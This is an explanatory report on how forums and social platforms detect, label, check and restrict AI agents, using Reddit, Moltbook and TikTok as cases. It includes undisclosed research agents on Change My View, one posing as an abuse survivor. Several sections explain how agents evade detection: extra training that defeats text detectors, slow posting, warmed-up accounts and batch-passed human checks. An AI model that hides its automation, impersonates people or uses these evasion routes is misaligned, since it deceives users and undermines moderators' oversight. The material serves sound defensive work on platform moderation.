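# Restricting and flagging AI agents on shared platforms when human review is scarce

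## AI agents on shared platforms and the people who review them

Forums, wikis, marketplaces and similar sites let large numbers of strangers post, edit and trade, and nearly all of them need moderation to enforce their rules. Automated accounts have long been part of these sites. Some scripts revert vandalism on wikis or post match results in sports forums, and others send spam. Language models have added a new kind of automated account that can hold a conversation, fill in a form and try something else when the first attempt fails. Platforms now have to decide which of these accounts to allow and how to tell them from people, and they have far fewer human reviewers than suspicious accounts.

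An AI agent is a program built on a language model that chooses and carries out actions on a platform with little or no human approval of each step. "Bot" is a broader term for any automated account, including one run by a script that posts the same reminder every Monday without using a language model. An operator is the person or organisation that runs an agent, and one operator may run thousands. A moderator is a person, paid or volunteer, who reviews cases and can restrict accounts or content. An undisclosed agent is one whose account has no label or registration marking it as automated.

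An agent on a forum might read a thread, reply in the tone of the other posters, and return later to argue with whoever answered. In 2025, researchers ran agents like this, without telling the forum's users, on Change My View, a Reddit community where people post an opinion and invite others to change their mind. According to *Reddit will tighten verification to keep out human-like AI bots*, Nana Bianca's repost of a TechCrunch story, the bots posted over 1,700 comments, some in the persona of an abuse survivor.

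On a marketplace, a customer might ask an agent for a used bicycle under 200 euros, and the agent searches the listings, writes to sellers and pays. The third setting is the application programming interface (API), which lets programs exchange data with a platform without opening its web pages. A software company's agent could use one to fetch every new post that mentions the company's product, sort the complaints from the questions, and publish answers. Agents can also click through the ordinary website instead, where their traffic looks much more like a person's.

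### What platforms object to

Before a platform can look for unwanted agents, it has to decide what makes them unwanted. It may object to automation itself, hidden automation, high volume, or harmful conduct. People probably confuse these objections because a spam operation raises all four at once, but each requires different evidence.

Suppose a support group for bereaved parents wants only people in its threads, however tactful an agent might be. Its moderators have to establish whether a person is behind each account, even though the comments themselves may contain nothing wrong. Reddit's sitewide rule is looser. The policy that its chief executive, Steve Huffman, set out in a post of 25 March 2026 permits registered automation under an "[App]" label. PPC Land's *Reddit bots threaten ad quality* (2026) noted that Huffman declined to act on AI-generated text sitewide. Engadget's *Reddit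 will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown* reported that Reddit wants a live human behind the account, whether or not that human writes with AI. Individual communities can set stricter rules, so a comment that a person drafted with a chatbot may be allowed in one community and forbidden in another.

If the objection is that an account hides its automation, a moderator needs to establish that software runs the account and that the account does not disclose this. A label removes the objection. In practice, the line between automated and human accounts is unclear. PPC Land described a volunteer moderator who uses a script for repetitive chores but writes every comment by hand in a browser. That account could show signs of automation and receive the [App] label, and Huffman acknowledged the grey area.

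Volume is the simplest thing to detect because the platform only has to count. Ten thousand requests a minute put the same load on a server whether an agent, an old script or a person sends them, so a platform can cap the rate without determining who or what is sending them. High volume can still do severe damage. Engadget attributed the collapse of the short-lived relaunch of Digg, a link-sharing site, to bot-driven spam of the kind Reddit now faces.

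The evidence of harmful conduct such as fraud, spam or rigged voting is the act itself, so it matters less whether a person or an AI agent did it. PPC Land's *Reddit at 21* reports that Reddit removes 2 million inauthentic votes each day. A detector of AI-written text would never find an account that only votes, because the account writes nothing. It would also flag many people who polish their comments with a chatbot, which Reddit's sitewide policy allows. Even a very accurate detector can therefore be the wrong tool for finding harmful conduct.

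### Who does the reviewing

Paid staff, volunteers and automated filters share the work of moderation, in proportions that vary by site. The big video and social networks employ moderators directly or hire them through contractors. Reddit relies on volunteer users to run its communities, and company administrators oversee them. On large platforms, filters usually check content first, and most removals happen without human review.

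Volunteer moderators often have less information than automated filters do. In January 2025, Reddit moderators complained that bot farms were using a new privacy setting to hide their posting history. Reddit's automated detection still had access to that history, but volunteers judging suspicious accounts did not. One moderator proposed requiring accounts to be a year old before they could hide anything, arguing that this would make bot farming more expensive.

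Human review is scarce on TikTok in the European Union. The company had 3,738 moderators for the region in the first half of 2026, down from 6,354 in October 2024, according to its transparency report (Drecksler, 2026, *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU*). That is about 50,000 users per moderator. In the same six months, TikTok removed about 104 million uploads, 94.1% of them automatically, with no person involved. If people had reviewed every removal, each moderator would have handled about 220 per working day, at about two minutes each, before reviewing any content that stayed up.

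The cuts have continued. On 1 July TikTok announced plans to cut 667 jobs in Ireland, mainly in its moderation and safety department, according to infoLibre's *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa*. Covalen, Meta's main moderation contractor there, had announced 720 redundancies in the spring. The Irish tech workers' union said the TikTok jobs at risk include the specialists who write the rules and those who know local languages and contexts.

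A Meta spokesperson said that in tests the company's newer AI systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and caught 10% more violations, according to *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026), a bdnews24 summary of reporting by The Guardian. Meta employees in the same article described "skeleton teams" after layoffs and said that the tools handle nuance badly, especially outside English, and quickly remove legitimate posts. Both accounts could be true, because average accuracy can improve across millions of easy cases while accuracy on difficult ones gets worse. An account that behaves a little oddly, perhaps because its owner writes in a second language with the help of a chatbot, is a difficult case.

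All these figures describe moderation in general, and most of the material comes from people. Agents make the imbalance worse because an operator can add a thousand accounts by paying for more computing, while a platform has to recruit and train new moderators.

### Reddit's removal figures

Reddit's published removal figures are easy to misread. The best known is Huffman's average of 100,000 accounts a day, or about 18 million in half a year. PPC Land described these as bot accounts and later amended its article to add that the number reflects a long-standing operation, with no recent increase. Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026) called them "accounts", which is safer because Huffman's category covers spam as well as harmful bots, and a person can post spam by hand. Reddit removes many of these accounts before any user sees them.

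Reddit users shared over 2.2 billion posts and comments from July to December 2025, and moderators and administrators removed more than 150 million, according to a TorrentFreak article on Reddit's transparency report, carried by chat.macaw.me. That is about 7% of everything posted, or more than 800,000 items a day. Spending one minute on each removed item would take about 1,700 people working eight-hour shifts every day.

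This total includes removals for all reasons, and a community's moderators may delete a person's post simply because it is off topic. Copyright explains very little of it. Van der Sar, in *Reddit's Copyright Removals Rise as Repeat Infringer Bans Drop*, reported about 259,000 copyright removals in the following half-year. The spam that Reddit's newest filters catch is also far below the total. In July, Hutchinson (2026), in *Reddit reports more than 23M daily spam views*, put it at about 25,000 posts and comments a day. The 23 million in the headline counts the times users would otherwise have seen a spam item, so one post in a busy community can add thousands.

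These figures use different units (accounts, posts and views), and none isolates AI agents. They also cover only what Reddit caught. Still, they show that no plausible number of volunteers or staff could examine every case, so any policy on agents has to work without full human review.

### The path of one case

A hypothetical forum has a handful of moderators. An account registered last week has recommended the same brand of water filter in the camping, parenting and gardening sections. Each comment was worded differently and appeared within seconds of a new thread opening.

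The case starts with a signal, which is any observation that raises suspicion. One common signal is speed. Reddit's tools use, among other things, how quickly an account tries to write or post, according to Slashdot's *Reddit Takes On Bots With 'Human Verification' Requirements*, which quoted TechCrunch. User reports are another signal, and Reddit intends to count even informal comments that accuse an account of being a bot. Some of its users quickly saw the risk that a group could report someone as a bot because it dislikes their opinions.

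The forum's software then combines the signals into a score that rises with the strength of the suspicion. Fast posting alone might mean that somebody pasted in prepared text, but it is harder to explain innocently when the account is a week old and keeps naming one brand. When the score passes a threshold chosen by the forum, the software flags the account as suspect. The flag does not by itself limit what the account can do.

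The next step is triage, which means deciding which cases the software handles alone, which go to a person, and in what order. If the water-filter account reaches a moderator, the moderator reads its history, compares it with similar accounts, and perhaps asks for some proof that a person is there. Reddit asks for such proof in what Huffman calls rare cases, and it may restrict accounts that fail. On a platform that automates as much as TikTok does, the case would more likely skip human review.

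A restriction is any limit on what an account can do or who sees its posts, from slower posting to a permanent ban. The forum might hold the account's comments until a moderator approves them, or remove the account. An announced restriction is one the forum tells the account about, with or without reasons. A silent restriction, also called a shadow ban, lets the account post as before, but other users see few or none of its posts.

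The last step is the appeal, in which a user asks for a restriction to be reviewed again. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act gives users the right to challenge decisions against their content or accounts, including shadow bans. Users there have appealed 165 million decisions through platforms' internal procedures, and platforms have reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions*. These decisions concern all kinds of content, and the 30% rate applies only to contested decisions. People with a good case are presumably more likely to appeal, so the error rate across all decisions may be much lower. However, users who never learn of a shadow ban can't contest it, so the statistics include few mistakes of that kind.

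### Words for the mistakes

A false positive is a person or a permitted agent that the platform wrongly flags or restricts. One Reddit user, replying to Huffman's announcement, said she lost an Instagram account after Instagram mistook her for a bot. Sending videos of herself did not help, and she found no human to appeal to. A false negative is an unwanted agent that the platform misses. The water-filter account would be one if it posted slowly enough to keep its score below the forum's threshold. Complaints reveal at least some false positives, but most false negatives go unnoticed, so a platform that counts only complaints will underestimate how many agents it misses.

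The base rate is the share of all accounts that really are unwanted agents. Nobody knows it exactly for any large platform, because measuring it would require a perfect detector, which nobody has. Precision is the share of flagged accounts that really are unwanted agents. TikTok has published a figure of this type for content. According to Social Media Today, the company confirmed 97.6% of its automated enforcement decisions as correct in the second half of 2025. A system can have high precision and still miss many violations if it acts only on the most blatant cases.

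Precision also depends heavily on the base rate. If unwanted agents are rare on a forum, a detector that rarely mistakes a person for an agent can still produce a list of suspects that is mostly people, because there are so many more people to misjudge. The base rate therefore determines where a forum can sensibly set its threshold, and the same detector may work well on a site with many bots but badly on a site with few.

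## Detecting an agent from what it writes and does

A forum has to infer whether a person or a program is behind an account from what the account posts, when it posts, how its browser connects, how it signed up, and which other accounts behave like it. To turn one of these traits into a score, developers compare accounts known to be human with accounts known to be automated, and the software raises the score of any account whose traits are more common among the automated ones. Because the score depends on those examples, detectors that look almost perfect in tests often do much worse on accounts that write or click differently from them.

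### Wording

Some text detectors use a language model to measure how predictable each word in a passage is. Language models tend to pick likely words, so these detectors rate a very predictable passage as more likely to be machine-written. Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT, two freely available detectors, work this way. Other detectors are classifiers trained on large collections of human and machine text. Both types do worse on unfamiliar material. Mao, Wei and colleagues (2025) explain in *A General Method for Detecting Information Generated by Large Language Models* that predictability depends on the model used to measure it, and that classifiers generalise poorly to models and subjects missing from their training data.

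Companies that sell detectors advertise near-perfect accuracy, including 99.98% for Pangram and 99.39% for GPTZero, according to *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026). On longer texts, other researchers have mostly confirmed that these two products rarely mistake human writing for a machine's. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), Pangram 4 flagged two of 20,100 web pages from a control period, when any flag was almost certainly a mistake. An open model flagged 1,593 of the same pages, about 8%. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Pangram and GPTZero made no errors on 200 human texts and 200 machine texts. But when a test finds no errors in *n* cases, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 3/*n*, which is 1.5% for each set of 200 texts.

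The false positive rate also depends on what counts as a flag. Both products have a "mixed" label for text that seems only partly machine-written. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested both on essays that applicants had submitted before ChatGPT existed. The "AI" label alone produced very few false positives. Counting "mixed" and GPTZero's less confident verdicts as well raised GPTZero's false positive rate about tenfold. A forum that forbids all chatbot help might want to count "mixed" too, but it would then flag many more people who had no help.

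Missed machine text is harder to measure, because outside a laboratory nobody knows for certain which texts a machine wrote. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compared Pangram and GPTZero on 1,000 news articles. GPTZero disputed 10 of the 500 articles that Pangram had labelled human, but it labelled as human 108 of the 500 that Pangram had labelled AI. Language also affects detection. In one benchmark, Pangram 4 caught 71% of the non-English machine text, and the open model caught 36%.

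Forum comments are often only a sentence or two long, so a detector has little text to analyze. In *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026) had language models imitate individual Reddit and Telegram users based on their past messages, then trained classifiers on the results. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen machine message gets a higher score than a randomly chosen human one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The best classifier reached 0.97 on messages from the same collection as the training data. On unseen posts from real Twitter bots, no classifier scored above about 0.72, and the Binoculars detector scored 0.55.

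Averaging the scores of all of an account's posts greatly improved detection. On the Twitter data, the best per-account AUC was 0.99, and 20 posts per account were enough to reach about 0.97. However, the bots in that dataset had revealed themselves in their own posts and ran on older models, so they were probably easier to catch than today's agents. Trokhymovych and colleagues advise against using their classifiers to ban accounts automatically.

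Averaging a detector's scores over many posts removes random errors but leaves consistent ones. Someone who drafts every comment with a chatbot because English is her third language may score as a machine on each of 20 posts, and the average will look more certain than any single score. In *Did I Just Browse A Website Written by LLMs?*, He, Govindan and Madhyastha (2025) pooled at least 15 pages per website and classified all 120 test sites correctly. They still flagged 16 (1.2%) of 1,315 sites whose pages all predated ChatGPT.

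An operator can also make the text itself harder to detect. *When Detection Fails* (Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko, 2025) tests detectors on generated tweets about 11 disputed topics, some from ordinary models and some from models given cheap extra training on real tweets. The best classifier, trained on output from the same model it was tested on, was 99.9% accurate on tweets from ordinary GPT-4o and 71.6% accurate after the extra training. GPTZero, used as sold, fell from 94.5% to about 50%, no better than chance. A forum would normally be closer to GPTZero's position, because an operator has no reason to share a private model whose output the forum could use to train a classifier.

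These weaknesses affect estimates of how much machine text a site contains. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) found that Fast-DetectGPT could reliably detect only one model, GPT-4o, in Reddit comments. A low count from Fast-DetectGPT is therefore weak evidence that agents are rare. *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) set a high threshold when measuring machine text on Reddit to avoid false positives, so its figures probably leave out a lot of machine text too.

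Careful human reading does not make up the difference. In the study by Dawkins and colleagues, 250 participants identified the source of ordinary GPT-4o tweets 61% of the time, and 54% after the model's extra training. Groups may do better, at least with pictures. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) measured 72% accuracy on r/RealOrAI, a Reddit community that judges whether images and other media are AI-made. The community wrongly called 55 of 166 real posts AI and missed 24 of 119 AI posts. If forum users also tend to mistake human posts for AI, many of their reports will be about people.

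Even a perfect text detector couldn't distinguish an agent from a person who pasted in a chatbot's draft, which Reddit's sitewide rules allow. An agent can also give a detector less text to analyze by posting slowly. At one comment a week, it takes nearly five months to produce 20 posts. In *Forums that forbid AI content… How's it going?*, a thread on the support site of the forum software Discourse, one community manager reported that the detectors they tried gave too many false positives. That forum now relies on its moderators to spot AI text, which the manager called exhausting.

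### Timing and volume

Timing looks more promising, since many agents run on a schedule. The best-known example is Moltbook, a Reddit-like social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. Most of its agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that keeps an agent going on its owner's computer. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenClaw has a scheduler, called a heartbeat, that fires every 30 minutes by default. Moltbook's setup adds the task of fetching the site's current instructions and following them, which usually means reading the feed and perhaps commenting or posting. The Decoder's *Moltbook, the 'thriving' social network for AI agents* also gives 30 minutes, but *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) gives four hours or more. Moltbook changed its instructions repeatedly in its first weeks, and owners can change the schedule,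 so each figure may be right for some agents.

A common measure of regularity is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by their average. Perfectly regular posting scores 0. Li computed it for 9,838 Moltbook accounts with at least five posts each. Li took scores below 0.5, found in 15.3% of accounts, as a sign of an agent following its own schedule, and scores above 1, found in 54.8%, as a sign of a person prompting the agent by hand. Zerhoudi and colleagues looked at the 100 most active accounts, counted comments as well as posts, and found 99 of them irregular. They saw bursts of posts, often less than a second apart, and concluded that scripts were sending them in batches. The two studies therefore drew opposite conclusions from irregular timing.

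An agent that runs on a fixed schedule can still post at irregular intervals. Suppose an agent wakes every 30 minutes and has a 10% chance of posting each time. The gaps between its posts average five hours, with a coefficient of variation of √(1 − 0.1), or about 0.95, so Li's method would put the account in the ambiguous middle. But its posts would still cluster around the same two points in every hour, and it would request the feed every half hour whether or not it posted. A forum can check its server logs for these requests, while outside researchers and volunteer moderators usually see only the posts.

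Li tested the method against a 44-hour shutdown, after which every operator had to reconnect their agents. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li attributes this to agents with an attentive human coming back first. But Li also reports a jump in accounts with regular timing over the first few days, and attributes it to scheduled agents resuming before the humans did. These explanations conflict, and Li had no confirmed labels to show which is right.

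Accounts run by people can have machine-like rhythms too. A nurse may read the forum during the same break every shift, a club secretary may schedule announcements, and someone back from holiday may answer 30 messages in ten minutes. Very high volume is easier to judge. The most active account in the study by Zerhoudi and colleagues made 58,995 posts and comments with a median gap of 0.012 seconds between them, which no person could do.

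Almost all of this evidence disappears if an agent posts a few times a day at varying hours, which only slows the operator down. Test results can hide this weakness. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) argues that standard benchmarks inflate scores by comparing bots with randomly chosen users. Most of those users are quiet, so a detector can score well just by separating busy accounts from quiet ones. The paper recommends testing on harmless people who post as often as bots do.

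### Traces of the connection and the browser

When a browser opens a page, it first sends the server a list of the encryption methods it supports, in order of preference, so that the two can agree on one. It then sends headers, short lines that name the browser, the preferred language and so on. A script on the loaded page can read the screen size and fonts and record key presses, scrolling and mouse movement. Engineers call the combination of these details a fingerprint.

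Two studies tested how well these traces identify agents that use a browser. In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) sent six agents through a test website 30 times each, along with 30 people and three traditional web crawlers, which are programs that copy pages automatically. In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) ran seven agents 1,000 times each through flight booking, shopping and a forum discussion, and compared them with 56 students. In both studies a classifier had to name the specific agent as well as tell agents from people. The results below are given as accuracy for the first study and F1 for the second. F1 combines precision with the share of true cases found, and a perfect score is 1.

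| What the classifier used | Kang and colleagues, accuracy | Wang and colleagues, F1 on familiar tasks | Wang and colleagues, F1 on an unfamiliar task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing of requests | 0.86 | – | – |
| Encryption details | 0.77 | – | – |
| Headers | 0.82 | – | – |
| Browser and device properties | – | 0.82 | – |
| Typing, scrolling and mouse | 1.00 | 0.999 | 0.63 to 0.80 |
| Everything combined | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 to 0.97 |

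Behaviour on the page was the strongest signal because current agents don't use a mouse and keyboard the way people do. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, the agents' pointers jumped straight to the button, while people left a continuous trail. Several agents pasted whole passages or filled in fields without pressing any keys. People typed far more slowly and unevenly, and often pressed one key before releasing the previous one. The classifier that combined behaviour with browser properties needed about a minute of activity to approach its best result. Cloudflare's free bot controls, which many websites use, fully blocked only one of the seven agents, probably because that agent identifies itself.

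The perfect scores come from small and uniform groups of people. Kang and colleagues had only 30 human sessions, so by the 3/*n* rule their result is consistent with a false positive rate of up to 10%. To protect privacy, all participants used one laptop belonging to the research team, so the classifier may have partly learned to recognise that laptop rather than people. When the researchers removed features that could reveal the machine or network, the F1 score for recognising people from encryption details fell from 0.97 to 0.84. The combined score stayed at 1.00 because the behavioural features did not depend on the machine.

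Ordinary visitors can share many of the agents' traits. Someone who navigates by keyboard or uses a phone leaves no mouse trail, a password manager fills forms without key presses, and many people write long comments in another program and paste them in. Privacy tools change headers and hide device details. A forum that treated missing mouse movement as proof of automation would flag many disabled users.

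Slowing down doesn't remove these traces, since an agent that waits an hour between comments still pastes its text and jumps to the button. Changing the agent's software can remove them. Kang and colleagues expect that imitating fine human movement and changing the encryption details would take substantial resources, but they did not test an agent that tried. They warn that their classifier may get worse as agents change. An agent that uses an API has no mouse or keyboard activity, so the forum can use only its connection details and the timing of its requests.

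### Sign-up and account history

Signs of an agent in an account's registration details include the account's age, how many others joined from the same internet address that hour, and patterns in the names. Li found Moltbook agents with names such as MoltBot_1, MoltBot_2 and MoltBot_3, which suggests that one operator registered them together. A forum can score these signs by counting how many recent accounts share an address, an email provider or a name pattern, and comparing the count with that of a normal day.

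Evidence on how well this works for AI agents is limited. *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (2026) suggests that account history is difficult for a language model to fake, because rewriting posts does not change an account's past. But its data came from English-language Twitter in 2017 and 2018, and its tests imitated language-model bots without using a language model. According to the paper, no public dataset of confirmed, manually labeled accounts of this kind existed at the time.

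Many harmless accounts are new, people often join in groups after a news story or on a teacher's instructions, and plenty have numbers in their usernames because the name they wanted was taken. An account can also avoid most sign-up signals by waiting until it is no longer new. TechSpot relayed complaints from moderators of Reddit's r/biohackers that companies were promoting products through "warmed up" accounts with ordinary-looking histories, and sometimes through real people they had paid. The moderators had learned to recognise the pattern but feared punishing innocent users.

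### Coordination between accounts

An operator who slows each account down needs more accounts to keep up the same volume, and coordination between those accounts can expose them. Detection software measures how often pairs of accounts appear in the same threads, how close together they post, and whether they vote for or link to the same things, then compares them with pairs of unrelated users. The resulting score measures the group's coordination, so it can be high even if each account looks normal on its own.

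Li found four accounts on Moltbook that wrote 131,399 comments, 32.4% of all comments in the initial dataset, almost all on a single day. When two or more of them commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Comparing the wording would not have exposed them, because their comments were more varied than those of an average account. An operator can run many accounts with little effort. According to Li, security researchers found about 17,000 people behind Moltbook's claimed 1.5 million agents.

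*Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* suggests looking for unusually dense networks of accounts and for simultaneous peaks in activity, but real people also act together. Football fans post at the final whistle, members of a patient group may all arrive to answer the same article, and a peak can equally come from people organising a campaign by hand. Longer and less regular delays would have hidden the 12-second gap, but a shared purpose is harder to hide. If 40 slow accounts each recommend the same water filter once a month, no single account looks odd, but the brand's name links them. The forum will notice that link only if it searches for the brand.

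### Combining the signals

A simple way to combine signals is to ask how much more common each trait is among agents than among people. If 40% of agents and 4% of people have a trait, the ratio is 10, and seeing the trait multiplies the odds that the account is an agent by 10. With three traits the calculation is:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × ratio 1 × ratio 2 × ratio 3

Three traits with a ratio of 10 would multiply the odds by 1,000. The odds beforehand come from the base rate.

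This multiplication is valid only if the traits are independent within each group, meaning that a person who has one is no more likely than other people to have another. Office workers may not meet this condition. Suppose 30 employees of one company join a forum during a lunchtime talk on gardening. They share an internet address, use identical laptops from their employer, sign up within ten minutes of each other, and post in the same section. With a ratio of 10 for each trait, the software would multiply each employee's odds by 10,000. But the traits occur together because the employees share a workplace and joined at the same event. If people who have one trait nearly always have the others, and the same is true of agents, the correct multiplier is close to 10.

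The browser studies contain similar overlaps. Wang and colleagues found that three different agents had the same browser fingerprint on a Mac because all three ran on the same computer. Kang and colleagues could split their agents into two groups by the order of their encryption methods, but they think the order reflects the host machine's processor. If a forum counted a suspicious encryption order and a suspicious device type as two pieces of evidence, both might come from the same rented server and amount to only one.

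One remedy is to group signals by their likely cause and count only the strongest in each group. Internet address, device and encryption details could form one group, and wording another. A classifier can also learn which traits occur together, but only if its training data include harmless examples. Neither browser study tested an office full of identical computers. The combined classifier in Wang and colleagues performed well on unfamiliar tasks, but the agents ran on the same machines as in training, so it may have been partly recognising the machines. *TRACE-Bot* (2026), which combines text with behaviour, reports better results than earlier detectors, but one of its two test sets is the collection of self-revealing Twitter bots that Trokhymovych and colleagues describe as easy to spot.

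General language models have not been good at detecting agents so far. In *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots*, La Gatta et al. (2026) prompted several small and mid-sized models to pick out bots on an older Twitter benchmark, and the best was correct about 67% of the time. Newer models may do better, but they would still need server logs and connection details, which the text of a post doesn't contain.

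Li expected irregular timing and promotional wording to occur together, since both were supposed to indicate human involvement. Li found no significant association between them and concluded that they measured different aspects of human involvement. Another possibility is that at least one of them tracks it weakly or not at all. If both tracked it well, accounts with one signal should have the other more often than chance, even if the signals were independent among accounts with human involvement and among those without.

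The forum's water-filter account comments quickly and across three sections, probably because a program watches for new threads, so its speed and spread should count as one piece of evidence. The repeated brand name is separate evidence, but of advertising, which a person could also do by hand.

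## Registration, human checks and questioning the agent

A forum can ask whether a program runs an account, as well as inferring it from wording and timing. It can invite operators to register their agents before any suspicion arises, and it can test a suspicious account by requiring a sign that a person is present or by questioning the account about its purpose. Asking takes far less data than inference, but the answer comes from the party with the most reason to mislead the forum.

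### Labels on Reddit

Reddit's "[App]" label has two versions, according to Help Net Security. Bots that run on the Developer Platform, Reddit's toolkit for building software on the site, show "Developer Platform App". Other automated accounts show "App", whether the developer registered them or Reddit identified them. Since 31 March 2026 the label has appeared on the account's profile instead of on its posts, so it covers everything the account does. Reddit encourages people who run scripts to give them a separate account. The volunteer moderator with the chore script could do this to keep the label off handwritten comments.

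Registration gives Reddit a developer to contact when a bot misbehaves. It also helps moderators rule out harmless bots. A timing detector would flag a script that posts match results every minute as spam, but a moderator who can see that the script is registered doesn't need to investigate it.

Rijo (2026), in *Reddit to halt public Data API access in March 2027*, put the number of registered apps at 14,000 in early October. Nobody knows how many automated accounts have not registered, so the figure is weak evidence of how well the scheme works. Many of the registered apps are probably ordinary bots rather than AI agents.

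Reddit first offered developers money to move their apps to its Developer Platform, then set deadlines. Apps that registered before the end of June could qualify for a bounty for moving, and Engadget's *Old Reddit could be the next casualty* mentions a $1 million programme to encourage the same move. The deadlines are in Reddit's October changelog, which Releasebot's *Reddit Release Notes* (2026) reproduces. Reddit stopped taking new requests for access to its public API on 31 October. On 12 January 2027 it will start cutting off apps whose developers have neither registered nor answered its messages, and in March it will close the rest of the public API.

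### What a human check shows

Reddit asks some unlabelled accounts to prove that a person runs them, and PPC Land suggests that these may include agents that use the ordinary website. Reddit started with passkeys and Face ID. A passkey is a cryptographic key that stays on the user's phone or computer or in their password manager. The device signs a message with the key only after the user unlocks it, usually with a fingerprint, face or PIN, and Reddit receives the signature but not the fingerprint.

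Reddit acknowledged in its announcement that a passkey shows only that "a human probably did something" and gives no proof of individuality, according to Biometric Update's *Reddit adds labeling for non-human accounts, weighs personhood verification methods*. The "probably" is warranted because some password managers keep passkeys in software, and an operator could in principle automate the unlocking.

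A passed check does not show that the person who unlocked the device writes the posts, or that anyone will monitor the account afterwards. Suppose an operator runs 1,000 accounts and Reddit asks each of them for a passkey once. At 30 seconds per check, one person could clear them all in a little over eight hours, and the agents would keep posting. The check adds work for the operator, since someone has to be available whenever Reddit asks, but it catches careless operators and unattended software much more reliably than it catches AI agents in general.

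This may be good enough for Reddit's sitewide rule, but it would not help the support group for bereaved parents.

Stricter methods fix only part of the problem. World ID, a biometric service that Huffman praised, can show that an account belongs to a distinct individual without giving Reddit a name. That would limit how many accounts an operator can run only if Reddit also capped accounts per person, and the operator could still pay other people to lend their identities. Government ID is Reddit's least preferred option, which it would use only where the law requires it. Slashdot lists the UK, Australia and some US states as places where the law may do so.

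Failing a check is also weak evidence, because some people have no suitable device and others will not give biometric data to any service. PPC Land reported that several users said they would leave if Reddit made ID checks mandatory. In Engadget's *Reddit is weighing identity verification methods to combat its bot problem*, Huffman described not knowing users' names as part of Reddit's promise to them.

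Reddit announced in its September changelog that if an account ignores the request, its posts and comments will be left out of recommendations until the owner either verifies that a person is there or registers the automation. This is milder than a ban, and it limits the damage when the owner is a person who missed the message. Under the same update, visitors to some removed posts may see a notice that the post came from an automated account that broke the spam rules, instead of just "Removed by Reddit". Reddit uses the new notice in a small set of cases where it has high confidence.

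The changelog does not say how many accounts Reddit has asked to verify or how many passed. Reddit reported a 20% fall in users' exposure to spam (Chen, 2026, *Reddit to combat AI with more AI*), but that was for January to March, before the checks began. There is no public evidence yet on how many undisclosed agents the checks have stopped or how many people they have wrongly restricted. The checks also reach only agents with accounts, and an agent can read Reddit without one. However, Reddit planned to test a login-only site in some markets outside the US from the last quarter of 2026, according to AdExchanger's *Reddit Is Going Login Only. Blame Google*.

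### Signed requests

An agent can also identify itself when it connects to a site. Programs have long done this by naming themselves in a header called the user agent, which anyone can fake. A careful site checks the sender's internet address against a list that the bot's company publishes, and Prosopo's *Web Bot Auth* (2026) points out that somebody has to keep that list current.

Web Bot Auth replaces the claimed name with a cryptographic signature. It works as follows:

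1. The operator creates a pair of keys, keeps the private one, and publishes the public one in a directory at a standard web address.
2. For each request, the agent's software uses the private key to sign a short text. IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for Bots* (2026), a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, requires this text to contain the address of the site or page, the times at which the signature was created and expires, an identifier for the key, and a fixed tag.
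3. Another header tells the site where to find the directory.
4. The site fetches the public key and checks the signature against it.

The signed text includes the site's address, so a dishonest forum cannot reuse an agent's signature to impersonate the agent on another site. The expiry time limits how long a stolen signature works.

The key's identifier is a fingerprint computed from the public key, so it can stably identify the agent or its operator. A forum can keep a record for each identifier and give more freedom to agents that have behaved well. But new keys are free, so an operator whose key has a bad record can start again with a new one. The forum therefore has to treat an unfamiliar key as cautiously as a week-old account.

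The protocol is in use although it is still a draft. Meunier and Major (2026), who work at Cloudflare and Google, published the first version adopted by an IETF working group, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, in September. Cloudflare had accepted signatures in its verified bots programme since 1 July 2025, according to Crawlbase (2026). *Verify an AI Agent* (2026) lists Anthropic and OpenAI as also using signed requests. These large companies have reputations to protect and would probably have identified themselves honestly anyway.

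When an agent works for a private individual, it is less clear whom its signature identifies. When Cloudflare introduced what it calls signed agents, it distinguished a company's own bot from an agent that books a flight for a user, perhaps through a browser that runs on another company's servers. If that company signs every request with one key, a forum can tell which browser service the agent uses but not which customer it works for. Blocking the key would then block every customer for what one of them did.

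Agent Community criticises the scheme for treating agents as an afterthought and for letting Cloudflare decide which ones are recognised. A small forum that relies on Cloudflare's list allows Cloudflare to set part of its policy, though it avoids the work of checking keys.

A valid signature is good evidence of who sent a request but, as Prosopo stresses, no evidence that the request is harmless. A platform can infer almost nothing from a missing signature, since people's browsers don't normally sign their requests either. An undisclosed agent that drives an ordinary browser on its owner's computer sends unsigned requests, as most visitors do.

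### Why an operator would declare an agent

Registration and signatures both depend on operators choosing to use them. If declared agents face tighter limits than hidden ones, the limits fall mainly on honest operators, and the forum's moderators learn least about the agents they most want to know about.

Consider an operator who cares only about how much an agent can post. Let *D* be the value of operating under the limits for declared agents, *H* the value of operating undisclosed without being caught, *p* the probability that the forum catches a hidden agent, and *L* the operator's loss when it does. Declaring pays if:

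D > (1 − p) × H − p × L

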